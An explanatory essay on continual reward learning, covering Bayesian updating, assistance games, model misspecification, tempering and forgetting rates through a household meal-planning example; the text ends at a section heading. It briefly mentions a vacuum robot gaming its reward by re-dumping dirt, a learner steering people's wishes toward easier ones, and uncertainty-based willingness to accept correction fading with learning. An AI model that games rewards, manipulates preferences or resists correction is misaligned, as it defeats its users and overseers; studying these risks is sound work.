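# Continual reward learning: updating an inferred reward function as the world changes, and how much uncertainty to keep

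## Learning a reward function while acting on it

In continual reward learning, an AI system keeps inferring what people want while acting on its current estimate. Writing a suitable objective by hand is hard even for simple tasks. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. Researchers therefore try to infer the objective from what people choose, correct, rate or stop. This section covers what happens when that inference never formally ends.

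Making an assistant adapt faster to lasting changes in what people want also tends to make it overreact to temporary ones, and most of the design problem is balancing the two. For example, a household assistant that plans meals and does the shopping observed a family for a month last year and estimated that they wanted quick dinners. Since then, one child has moved out and a parent has taken up cooking for pleasure. If the assistant stopped learning after that month, it still orders jars of pasta sauce, and each correction from the family lasts only one evening. If it instead treats everything it observes as strong evidence of what the family wants, a guest's request for a vegan meal on Saturday leads it to drop meat from the shopping list by Monday. When the oven breaks and somebody orders pizza, the assistant starts ordering pizza too.

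A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the system tries to make that number as large as possible. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a map from complete histories, meaning everything the system did and observed from start to finish, to real numbers. The *true reward* is the function that would capture what the person wants, and the system never sees it. The *inferred reward* is the system's current estimate of the true reward, including any uncertainty. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the system assigns to the possible rewards before seeing a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the set it assigns afterwards.

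### One choice, one update

Bayes' rule says how to get from prior to posterior. For a reward function r and an observed choice c,

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

The last term is the prior. The middle term is the probability that a person with reward r would have made that choice, and it has to come from a *human model*, an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward. The standard one is the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality, which has a long history in economics and psychology. In this model the probability of an option is proportional to exp(reward / noise):

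P(c | r) = exp(r(c) / T) / Σ exp(r(c′) / T)

The sum runs over all the options the person had, and T is the noise in their choices. The person almost always takes the best option when T is near zero and chooses almost at random when T is very large.

Suppose the assistant considers only two rewards. Under "quick", a ready-made dinner scores 2 and a home-cooked one scores 1. Under "home-cooked", the scores swap. The prior is 90% on "quick". Tonight the family cooks from scratch. With T = 1, a family with the "quick" reward does this with probability e / (e + e²), about 0.269, and a family with the "home-cooked" reward does it with probability 0.731. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.9 × 0.269 = 0.242 and 0.1 × 0.731 = 0.073. Dividing each by their sum gives a posterior of 77% on "quick" and 23% on "home-cooked", which becomes tomorrow's prior. A second home-cooked dinner lowers "quick" to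 55%, and a third lowers it to 31%.

How far one dinner moves the assistant's estimate depends on T, which the designer usually has to guess. At T = 0.25, a single home-cooked dinner drops "quick" from 90% to 14%, which makes the assistant jumpy. At T = 4, the same dinner only drops it to 88%. The estimate can also go stale while the assistant is still learning. At T = 1, every ready-made dinner multiplies the odds on "quick" by e and every home-cooked one divides them by e, so a surplus of sixty ready-made dinners takes sixty home-cooked ones to undo. The assistant would be wrong for two months despite updating every night.

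*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the same noisy-choice model covers comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections, praise and even switching a robot off, provided the designer specifies which options the person was choosing among and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to. Hitting the off switch, for example, is a comparison in which the person chooses the robot stopping over the robot continuing as it was going to. But the options are often implicit, and the designer can get them wrong. For example, people tend to reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so a system that treats praise as an absolute score misinterprets it.

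In practice the full calculation is often intractable. Jeon and colleagues note that designers either approximate it or compute only the single reward that best fits the data. The second approach is common with neural networks, and it gives the system an estimate without any measure of its uncertainty.

### Learning first, or learning throughout

Learning a reward and optimising it have usually been separate stages. In the common recipe for language models, which Wu (2025) describes in *Sailing by the Stars*, people first compare pairs of responses. A developer trains a *reward model* (a network that scores outputs by predicting how people would judge them) on those comparisons, then fine-tunes the language model to score well. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective, describes an early and much more ambitious plan to infer human values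 from a huge database of behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise the result. The researcher calls the plan very naive and adds that people saw many problems with it at the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a two-phase system, which gets no more evidence once deployment begins, does best from then on by acting as if the average reward under its posterior were the true one. In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot begins with all values of θ equally likely. The person can make two items and, in one version, makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. A robot that sees two staples therefore has a posterior spread evenly from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It can make 90 of one item or 50 of each, so it makes 90 staples, for an expected value of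 75.

That is the right answer for the evidence the robot had. But if the person's taste moves to θ = 5/6 the following month, the 90 staples will be worth 15, while 90 paperclips would be worth 75. A robot that has finished its learning phase will never detect the change.

In the continual design, which Armstrong and colleagues call "one life" learning, the system learns the reward and optimises it at the same time. Small versions have existed for years. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Relational Chains for Robot-Centered Smart Home* (2014) describes a robot that monitored eight household objects, learned a preliminary reward function from one day of samples, and acted on it the next day. The robot added the occupants' corrections to its training set and learned a new reward function from the enlarged set, and this cycle ran for seven days. The cleaning robot in *Online Inverse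 Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (2017) updated its reward function after every observed movement, assuming that the areas people visit most need the most cleaning. It was tested on 5,000 simulated human actions, which shows that the computation works but provides little evidence about how the robot would perform with real occupants.

In continual learning, the system acts while it learns, so its actions affect the feedback it will learn from. The two-phase design mostly avoids this problem.

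### The assistance game

The best-known way to combine learning and acting in one problem is the *assistance game*. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) gave an early form of it in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In their version, a person picks a goal, such as a folder to save a file in. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant tries to maximise the person's expected total reward. Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment, acting in a fixed way whatever the assistant does.

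In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player too. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a reward R that depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person observes θ; the robot starts with a prior over it. Each player's strategy is judged by the expected sum of the shared reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a single time step in which the robot starts with a prior over θ, the person acts, and the robot computes its posterior before acting.

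The robot learns about θ only because a better estimate helps it get more of the shared reward later, so asking a question or waiting for a hint can be worth a small loss now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot loses no reward by basing its actions only on the current state and its posterior over θ, so it needs no other memory of the past.

The person also has a reason to teach. In the office supplies example with θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each item is worth 1.00, so someone thinking only of their own turn makes two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is below a half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50, so the person would have lost 0.02 on their own turn and gained 4.1 on the robot's. In the optimal solution, the person makes one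 of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, while a person who ignores the robot does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The same action therefore carries different information depending on whether the person is teaching, and a robot with the wrong model of the person will infer the wrong posterior from good evidence.

For years these games had around ten possible rewards or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a house-building game in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. In one episode the assistant built the walls too high. When the player broke a single block, the assistant inferred the intended height and removed the other extra blocks. With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71% to 80%. In a study with human players,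 it also reduced the number of actions they needed. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual training for chat assistants gives a model little reason to stay unsure about what its user wants, because a single highly rated reply gets more reward than a clarifying question.

Earlier definitions of the assistance game limit how the person's wishes can change. In the 2016 definition, θ is static while the robot's estimate of it changes, and in the 2014 definition, the goal changes only between episodes. Newer work relaxes this limit. For example, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents an online version where the preference may differ every round.

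### Three reasons to update

In the example of the family that has begun to cook, the assistant might have to revise its estimate for any of three reasons, and each implies something different about last year's evidence.

*The person has changed.* A parent who used to find cooking a chore now enjoys it, so last year's evidence was accurate but no longer applies. Rational choice theory has usually taken preferences as fixed and given, as Dietrich and List (2010) observe in *Where do preferences come from?*, so it offers little guidance on this case. In robotics, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) models how people switch between internal "preference modes", which are something like moods and determine the reward a person is pursuing at the moment.

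*The situation has changed, and the same wishes now imply something new.* The parent has started working from home, so a slow dinner no longer takes up the family's evening. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that may pass right over a cold stove but should keep well away from a hot one, though the owner's wish for safety is the same in both cases. A system that treats every stove temperature as a new task has to learn a new reward each time. The paper's method separates how much the owner cares about safety from how much a given distance from the stove matters at a given heat. In simulations, this cut the number of preference questions needed for equal accuracy by a factor of ten. The assistant should keep the old evidence in this case, because the quick dinners should return if the parent goes back to the office.

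*The estimate was wrong from the start.* The family always liked home cooking, but the assistant happened to observe them during a month of exams and overtime. In an example from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. From the booking alone, a system would guess that the traveller likes expensive JetBlue flights. But the request mentions only the airline, and the traveller may well prefer cheap tickets when other things are equal. If the system learned "expensive", it has to reinterpret the old evidence and revisit anything else it inferred from it.

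A new situation is not always easy to distinguish from a change in the person. Dietrich and List propose that preferences rest on whichever properties of the options are salient to a person, and can change when new properties become salient. A shopper who reads where a shirt was made and puts it back has arguably both met a new situation and changed.

### Why behaviour alone often cannot separate them

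Each of these explanations predicts the same home-cooked dinners. If "they have changed", "their evenings are longer" and "we misjudged them" all give tonight's dinner a probability of 0.731, Bayes' rule multiplies all three by the same number and leaves their relative odds at their prior values. A hundred more dinners like it wouldn't separate them either. Last year's record can help, but only if the assistant knows what last year was like, because a busy month looks much like a month of not caring about food.

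Some of this ambiguity exists even when nothing changes, because infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that rewards which vary over time make the problem worse, since the ambiguity can then arise at every time step. A system free to suppose a new reward each evening can explain any sequence of dinners, and so learns nothing from them. The proposed solution is to add structure, for example by preferring explanations in which the reward changes as few times as possible. This is reasonable, but it relies on the designer's assumption that people's rewards rarely change, which will be wrong for a family whose preferences change often.

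Behaviour can also change while the reward, the situation and the estimate all stay the same, because the parent may still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees only the actions of someone still learning. Suppose the observer knows only that the person's average loss, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. Then for any inference method there is a person of this kind for whom the error in the inferred reward values never shrinks on average. The observer can still learn what to do by a very crude method, which is to assume that the person's most recent choice is the best one. To recover the reward values, Abdel Sadek and colleagues need a stronger assumption, that the person follows the noisy-choice model with an estimate of their own reward that converges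 on the truth. The observer can then infer the values by counting how often the person takes each option.

This result seems more discouraging for an assistant than it may first appear, because knowing the family's favourite dinner is enough only until the shop runs out of it. Then the assistant needs to know how the other options compare. More encouragingly, *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports that treating people who are still learning as if their behaviour were settled does harm, while modelling them as learners gives good results in most cases, even when the details of the learning model are wrong.

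If the assistant can tell the explanations apart at all, it usually needs another kind of evidence. It can use the words that came with a choice, as in the flight example, or ask a question that isolates one factor. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, for example, show a user two scenes and ask only in which one the robot better respects the distance to the stove. The assistant can also wait for the old situation to recur.

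### The decisions a designer faces

The designer first has to choose which rewards the system can consider and which human model it uses, because Bayes' rule only shifts probability among rewards that the prior includes. The designer then has to choose how quickly old evidence loses weight. The right rate depends on what changed, since a change in the person is a reason to forget old evidence, while a change in the situation is a reason to keep it. With language models, this is partly an engineering problem, because somebody has to decide where to record a user's wishes and what may overwrite them.

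More data will not settle whether a system that can follow a person's changing wishes should act on past, present or future wishes when they conflict. The system also influences how those wishes change, so the designer needs some protection against it pushing the learning process towards wishes that are easier to satisfy.

That has to come before deciding how the system should act while several rewards remain possible. It could act on their average, as in the staples example, act more cautiously, or ask people first. Designers also hope that a system unsure of the true reward will let people correct it by overruling it or switching it off. If uncertainty is what makes the system accept correction, the designer also has to plan for the fact that every update that works as intended reduces that uncertainty.

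## Choosing which rewards the system can consider

Before an assistant observes any dinners, its designer has already limited what it can learn. The designer chooses a *hypothesis space* (the set of reward functions the system can consider), spreads prior probability over that set, and picks a human model. *Misspecification* means that the true reward lies outside the hypothesis space or the human model is wrong. Some misspecification is close to unavoidable. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, observes that the assumptions behind Bayes' rule almost never hold exactly in practice.

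### What the prior rules out

Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so a reward that starts at zero probability stays there. If the designer only thought of "quick" and "home-cooked" families, the assistant will never conclude that a family cares about eating together. It will interpret everything the family does, including complaints, as evidence about cooking.

A very small prior has almost the same effect for a long time. Suppose a family that likes home cooking cooks on 60% of evenings, but would cook on only 40% under the rival hypothesis. Each home-cooked dinner multiplies the odds on "home-cooked" by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each ready-made dinner divides them by 1.5. If the designer set the starting odds at one in a million, the assistant needs about 170 evenings on average to reach even odds. This is a form of *early-error lock-in*, in which later evidence corrects a wrong early estimate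 too slowly to be useful, and here the wrong estimate is the prior the designer chose before seeing any evidence.

Including the true reward isn't always enough either, since other rewards may fit the same behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues base a proof on the simplest case, a person who always picks the same option. This is optimal if that option is worth 1 and the others 0, but also if all the options are worth the same. Similarly, a family that buys the same pasta sauce every week may love it or may not care about sauce. If the assistant assumes only that people choose well, it must rely on its prior to distinguish these explanations, even though they could call for different purchases if the price doubled.

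### How a learner becomes sure of something false

Suppose a family wants to cook when everybody is at home. They cook on 80% of those evenings and on 30% of the others. The two kinds of evening are equally common, so the family cooks on 55% of evenings overall. The assistant has no feature for who is at home. It considers two hypotheses and starts with even odds between them. "Home-cooked" predicts cooking on 60% of evenings, and "quick" predicts 40%.

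Over 200 evenings, the family cooks about 110 times and doesn't cook about 90 times. "Home-cooked" gains a factor of 1.5 on each of the 110 evenings and loses it on each of the 90, which leaves odds of 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1. In logarithms, the expected log-odds are

200 × (0.55 − 0.45) × ln 1.5 ≈ 8.1

The assistant is now 99.97% sure of a false hypothesis. It buys fresh ingredients every day, but the family leaves them in the fridge on 70% of the evenings when somebody is out. It also sees almost no point in asking, because it calculates that it has almost nothing left to learn. The odds measure only how much better the first hypothesis fits than the second, so they can be high even when both fit badly. If the evenings are independent, about 7% of such families would by chance cook on fewer than 100 of the 200 evenings, and their assistants would favour "quick" instead.

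The general result is sixty years old. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, on what the prior allows and on how the observations really arise. That set contains the available hypotheses closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true rate p and a predicted rate q is

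D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the average log-probability a hypothesis loses per observation compared with the truth. At a true rate of 55%, "home-cooked" loses 0.005 per evening and "quick" loses 0.046. The gap of about 0.041, multiplied by 200 evenings, gives the 8.1 again.

Berk also showed that the set may contain more than one hypothesis, and that the posterior then need not settle. If the family cooks on exactly half of all evenings, both hypotheses are equally wrong. The assistant's log-odds then drift like a random walk, so given long enough it will be confident of each hypothesis in turn. After 200 evenings the standard deviation of the log-odds is 5.7, which corresponds to odds of about 300 to 1 for one hypothesis or the other.

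Flexible models have the same problem. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version of Berk's result for models with infinitely many parameters in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006). Jewson points out that when a model has finitely many parameters, using the wrong model is generally worse than weighting the prior badly, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate and the effect of a wrong model doesn't.

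The result becomes less predictable when the learner also acts. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies a learner that chooses an action in each period, observes the consequence and updates its beliefs over a set of hypotheses that are all wrong. The paper shows that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, given how often the learner has taken each action so far. The learner's beliefs then determine its next action, which changes which hypothesis is closest. In some of the paper's examples the learner's actions never settle, and in some even the proportions of its actions keep changing.

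This could happen to the dinner assistant. Suppose it learns only on evenings when it asks the family what to buy. If it asks mostly at weekends, when everybody is at home, it observes cooking 80% of the time and becomes sure of "home-cooked". If it asks mostly on weekdays, when somebody is usually out, it observes cooking 30% of the time and becomes sure of "quick". Two assistants with the same prior could therefore serve the same family for a year and become certain of opposite conclusions.

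### When the human model is wrong

A wrong reward can end up more probable than the true one even when the hypothesis space includes both. Suppose a family is vegetarian, and the assistant considers two rewards. The "vegetarian" reward gives a meatless dinner a score of 4 and a dinner with meat a score of 0, while the "no preference" reward gives both the same score. The designer uses the noisy-choice model with T = 0.25, which assumes very little noise. About one evening in twenty, a visiting uncle cooks a dinner with meat.

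Each meatless dinner doubles the odds on "vegetarian", since such a dinner is almost certain under that reward and has a 50% chance under the rival. But the model gives a vegetarian family only about a one in nine million chance of choosing meat, so each of the uncle's dinners divides the odds by more than four million. It takes 22 meatless dinners in a row to offset one visit, and the uncle comes every twenty evenings. The assistant therefore becomes more and more certain that the family doesn't care whether it eats meat, even though it avoids meat 95% of the time.

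The designer made this mistake by assuming that every dinner reflects the family's own choice. Jewson explains that the penalty for a wrong prediction grows without limit as the predicted probability approaches zero, so a few odd observations can determine the result. The traditional fix is a model with heavier tails, which assigns more probability to surprising events. Here the designer could add a 5% chance that a dinner is unrelated to the family's wishes. Each of the uncle's visits then divides the odds by only 20, and "vegetarian" ends up much more probable. However, the assistant also reacts more slowly when the family really does start eating meat.

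### Widening the hypothesis space

The most direct remedy for a missing reward is to add it. If the assistant also considers a family that cooks on 80% of evenings when everybody is at home and on 30% of other evenings, this third hypothesis is favored over "home-cooked" by about 1,000 to 1 after 50 evenings. But somebody has to think of including who is at home, and the assistant has to be able to observe it.

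The designer may think of the new hypothesis only after several months. The assistant can then score it against all the old evidence only if it kept its full record, including who was home each evening, rather than just its posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot in their assistance game needs no memory beyond the posterior, but the proof assumes that the set of possible rewards is fixed. A designer who expects to revise that set therefore has a reason to store more than the posterior, although this takes more storage and increases privacy risks.

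A designer can also let the system consider a broad class of rewards without naming each one. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, study robots that physically assist people whose trade-offs between outcomes such as effort aren't known in advance. Their system models the user's reward with a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth curves of almost any shape, and learns the reward from comparisons between the latest trial and the one before. The Gaussian process can capture interactions between outcomes that a weighted sum would miss.

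This flexibility requires more data, which are slow to collect because the user must try a new setting for every comparison. The simulations assume two minutes per trial, so 200 comparisons would take 400 minutes. The Gaussian process also covers only functions of the outcomes that the designer chose to measure. By default, Park and Collins drew their simulated users' rewards from the same type of Gaussian process that the system assumes, so those tests mostly show how well it learns when its hypothesis space is right. They ran a separate stress test with missing features, which is closer to what a designer would face with real users.

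With a neural network, the hypothesis space is whatever the architecture and training allow the network to represent, and it may not be written down anywhere. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that takes a new person's choices between pairs of responses and predicts the next choice without retraining. They prove that for some people its predictions stay wrong even with unlimited examples. The network averages the choices and then applies a single linear map, fixed in training. Because the relation between a person's reward and that average is curved, no fixed linear map can recover the reward correctly from the average for everybody.

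Sun and colleagues conclude that binary choices alone are not enough, so they add response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Response times are probably useful evidence, but the theorem seems to support a narrower conclusion, because it covers a single-layer network with a simplified form of attention. In the same setting, an ordinary logistic regression fitted separately to the new person's choices would recover the reward if the comparisons were varied enough. The limit comes from how this network uses the choices, and a designer who looked only at the training data wouldn't see it.

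A larger space also makes it easier to fit noise. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) warns that a robot which keeps expanding its set of objectives to match new data may overfit to the most recent observations. It adds that even a complex model may leave something out, so the robot should be able to recognise when it doesn't understand.

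### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

Ordinary Bayesian learning compares the hypotheses it is given without checking whether any of them is right. The team's earlier paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), shows how this can go wrong with a robot arm carrying a cup. A person pushes the arm because they want it to stay further from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it does have one for distance from the table. The push also happens to change that distance, so the robot wrongly learns to carry the cup closer to the table.

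The proposed solution is to treat the noise level as unknown. The noisy-choice model has a confidence parameter β, which is 1/T in the notation used so far. A high β means the person's actions closely follow the reward. The robot keeps a joint posterior over rewards and β. If some reward explains the person's behaviour well, the posterior concentrates on that reward and a high β. If no reward does, the posterior spreads across all the rewards at low values of β. At β = 0, every reward predicts the same random behaviour, so the robot keeps its prior over rewards.

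Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the reward weights so that values of β can be compared across hypotheses. This step is necessary because doubling all the reward values and halving β gives exactly the same predictions, so β means nothing by itself.

The full calculation is too slow for a robot that has to react while somebody is pushing it. The 2018 method therefore estimates β from wasted effort:

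β̂ = k / (2 (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, k is its number of dimensions, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. If a person wants the cup lower and pushes straight down, u is close to u* and β̂ is large. β̂ is small if they push mostly sideways and lower the cup by accident, because they have used far more effort than lowering it required. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the correction concerns its known features and scales its update accordingly, from no update at a probability of 0 to a full update at 1.

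Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who corrected a robot arm in four household tasks. In the two tasks where people corrected a feature that the robot didn't know about, the method left the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what people had been told to teach than ordinary learning did. In the other two tasks there was no significant difference, so the extra caution did no visible harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but not that the robot understood them better. This makes sense because the method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing without teaching it the right one. The study was small, and ten of the 12 had a technical background.

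How the robot should respond to low confidence depends on the setting. The 2020 paper suggests that when every reward's most probable β falls below a threshold, a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask, while a robot doing its own task near a person could discard the correction and carry on. Discarding the correction seems a worrying default if the person was pushing the arm away from their body.

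The check can also miss a problem. In another experiment, 12 people guided the arm while keeping the cup away from themselves, again a feature the robot lacked. From one starting position, some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop on the table, and the robot became confident that they were protecting the laptop. The robot made the opposite error when people demonstrated keeping the cup near the table. Its formula favoured dropping to table height at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so correct demonstrations looked like noise to the robot. Combining all 12 demonstrations corrected the second error. In the first case, it lowered the robot's confidence, but "avoid the laptop" remained the top explanation by a small margin.

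Missing features can look like noise. For the family that cooks when everybody is at home, an assistant that may adjust β can keep the "home-cooked" feature, halve its confidence in the family's consistency, and predict cooking on 55% of evenings. This matches the overall rate, so nothing prompts the assistant to ask a question. To find the mistake, the designer has to look for a pattern in the errors, such as more cooking than predicted at weekends and less during the week. Bobu and colleagues expect this confusion to become more common as hypothesis spaces grow more expressive, and they think only much more, and more varied, input can resolve it.

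### Tempering the evidence

A designer who suspects misspecification but can't locate it can weaken all the evidence. This is called *tempering*, and it raises the likelihood to a power w, usually below 1:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r)^w × P(r)

With w = 0.1, the log-odds in the dinner example fall from 8.1 to 0.81, and the odds from about 3,300:1 to 2.25:1. The assistant still leans towards "home-cooked", but has good reason to ask. With only two options and two mirror-image hypotheses, tempering at 0.1 has the same effect as assuming that the family's choices are ten times noisier. In general, tempering and assuming more noise have different effects, because changing T also changes what each hypothesis predicts.

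Tempering only delays the false certainty. After 2,000 evenings, the assistant with w = 0.1 is back at odds of 3,300 to 1. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a general form of this result, in which a tempered posterior's predictions still converge on those of the single best-fitting hypothesis as long as the exponent stays bounded. Tempering also delays true conclusions. If the family really cooks on 60% of evenings, an ordinary learner reaches odds of 20 to 1 in about 37 evenings on average, and the tempered one takes about a year.

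Choosing the exponent is hard. *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (2017) notes that too high a value understates the uncertainty and too low a value overstates it. SafeBayes, a method from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), tries a series of exponents such as 1, 1/2 and 1/4. For each one, it works through the data in order, uses the tempered posterior to predict the next observation, and adds up the losses. It then picks an exponent based on these totals. This takes more computation and needs enough past data to tell the exponents apart.

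A simpler proposal is to choose the exponent by checking whether the fitted model could plausibly have produced the observed data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) finds that this check fails in Gaussian models, which are among the simplest in statistics. It seems that a designer would have to test any exponent on the kind of data the assistant will see before adopting it.

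Another approach, from *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025), chooses the posterior by scoring the prediction of the whole mixture of hypotheses. Bayes' rule in effect scores each hypothesis separately and averages the scores. For the family that cooks 55% of the time, the best mixture gives 75% to "home-cooked" and 25% to "quick", since 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. The method converges on that mixture and stays there as it observes more dinners. If one of the hypotheses is true, the method concentrates on it, as ordinary Bayesian learning does.

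This seems attractive for an assistant that should stay unsure, but it has a practical drawback and two limits. McLatchie and colleagues note that there is no simple rule for updating the old posterior with a new observation, so the assistant would have to keep its data and redo the calculation. The assistant would also be wrong to read a 25% weight on "quick" as a 25% chance that the family is a "quick" family, and asking them which of the two they are would produce a misleading answer either way. Finally, the assistant stays unsure only if the hypotheses err in different directions. If the family cooked on 70% of evenings, the best available mixture would be 100% "home-cooked", and the assistant would again be sure of something false.

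### People who are still learning what they like

Most models of human behavior assume that a person already knows what they want and acts on it, with some noise. A parent who has just taken up cooking doesn't fit this assumption. They try a fish curry, find that they dislike it and never make it again. A standard learner treats the decision to cook the curry as evidence that they like fish.

In the setting of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the observer of such a person has to estimate the reward function at every step. How accurate these estimates can be depends on what the observer may assume about how the person learns.

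The weaker assumption is that the person has *no regret* in the long run. Regret is the total reward the person would have earned by always taking the best option, minus what they actually earned:

Regret(N) = N × R(best) − [R(a₁) + … + R(a_N)]

A person is a no-regret learner if their regret grows more slowly than the number of choices N. An observer can learn the best option from such a person's choices, but generally not the reward values. The proof uses a person who always picks the same option. That person has zero regret whether the other options are worthless or equally good. No estimate of the rewards can be close to the truth in both cases, so in the worst case the observer's total error grows in proportion to N. However, an observer who always copies the person's last choice loses at most one unit of reward more than the person does.

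The stronger assumption is that the person chooses noisily, based on a reward estimate that converges on the truth. The observer can then estimate the rewards from how often the person chooses each option. If p(a) is the share of choices that go to option a, its estimated reward is T × ln p(a), shifted by a constant. For example, suppose a family cooks on 55% of evenings, buys a ready-made dinner on 35% and orders takeaway on 10%. With T = 1, the estimated reward for home cooking is ln(55/10) ≈ 1.7 higher than for takeaway.

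The observer's error comes from the randomness of the choices and the person's own remaining ignorance. If the person's total error grows like the square root of N, the observer's total error grows at about the same rate, so the average error per step shrinks towards zero. Errors in an option's estimated share matter most when the option is rare. If the true share of takeaway is 5% instead of 10%, the estimate of takeaway's value is off by 0.69, while the same five-point error in the share of home cooking shifts its value by less than 0.1. The method also requires T, and it can't start until the person has tried every option at least once. It is still unknown whether an observer can match the person's whole pattern of choice probabilities at the rate that Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture.

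A person's learning can also be a source of information, though these results treat it mainly as an obstacle. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* compares simulated learners with simulated experts, who have finished learning but still choose with some noise. In its smallest example, one button usually gives an apple and the other usually gives a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are swapped. The more often they are swapped, the less an expert's choice affects which fruit they get, and so the less it reveals. If each button gives each fruit half of the time, the expert's choices reveal nothing. A learner's first press also reveals nothing. But if the learner gets an apple and presses the same button again, they probably like apples, however unreliable the buttons are.

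The paper constructs an environment in which an expert would behave identically under any of four possible rewards, so watching the expert never changes the observer's prior. After up to 500 demonstrations by a learner in the less noisy condition, the observer was practically certain of the right reward. In a more natural test, on a small grid where moves sometimes slip, learners were more informative than experts when both chose noisily, but less informative when both chose precisely.

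The observer gets this benefit only by modelling the demonstrator's learning. The grid test had 25 possible rewards, so the prior probability of the right one was 4%. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who mistook a learner for an expert gave the right reward a probability barely above 4%, as did one who mistook an expert for a learner. When the demonstrator was a typical learner, an observer who modelled the learning but got its details wrong still gave the right reward a probability of at least 20% in most of the incorrect settings.

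All of these experiments used simulated people, and the observer knew what each learner had experienced and initially believed. A household assistant would have to know that the family had tried the curry and that it was their first. As a precaution, experimenters usually let people practise before recording their choices, which works when learning the reward is a separate phase. An assistant that learns during deployment will often observe people's first attempts, and it needs to treat the curry and the month without fish that followed as a single piece of evidence.

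## Setting how fast old evidence fades

An assistant may act on outdated preferences even when the right reward function is among those it considers, because ordinary Bayesian learning gives a dinner from last January the same weight as last night's. *Drift* is change over time in what a person wants, and the *forgetting rate* is how fast old evidence loses weight as new evidence arrives. A higher forgetting rate helps the assistant notice real changes sooner, but also makes it more likely to overreact to temporary circumstances such as guests or a broken oven.

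### Why a learner that assumes a fixed reward grows stubborn

The arithmetic is simplest when the reward is a single number. Suppose the family rates every home-cooked dinner, and each rating equals the true reward for home cooking plus random noise with a variance of 1. The assistant starts with no opinion. If it assumes that the reward is fixed, Bayes' rule makes its estimate m the plain average of the ratings y, which it can update one rating at a time:

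m(n) = m(n − 1) + (1/n) × [y(n) − m(n − 1)]

The bracketed term is the gap between the new rating and the old estimate. The tenth rating closes a tenth of that gap, and the 101st closes about 1% of it. The variance of the estimate is 1/n, so after 100 ratings the standard deviation is 0.1.

Now suppose the reward jumps by one point after 100 ratings. After k more ratings, the average has covered k/(100 + k) of the distance, so halving the error takes another 100 ratings. The assistant grows more confident during this time, even though it is wrong. After those 100 ratings, its estimate is still off by 0.5, but the standard deviation it calculates for that estimate has fallen to 0.07. If the jump comes after 1,000 ratings, halving the error takes another 1,000.

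### A filter that expects change

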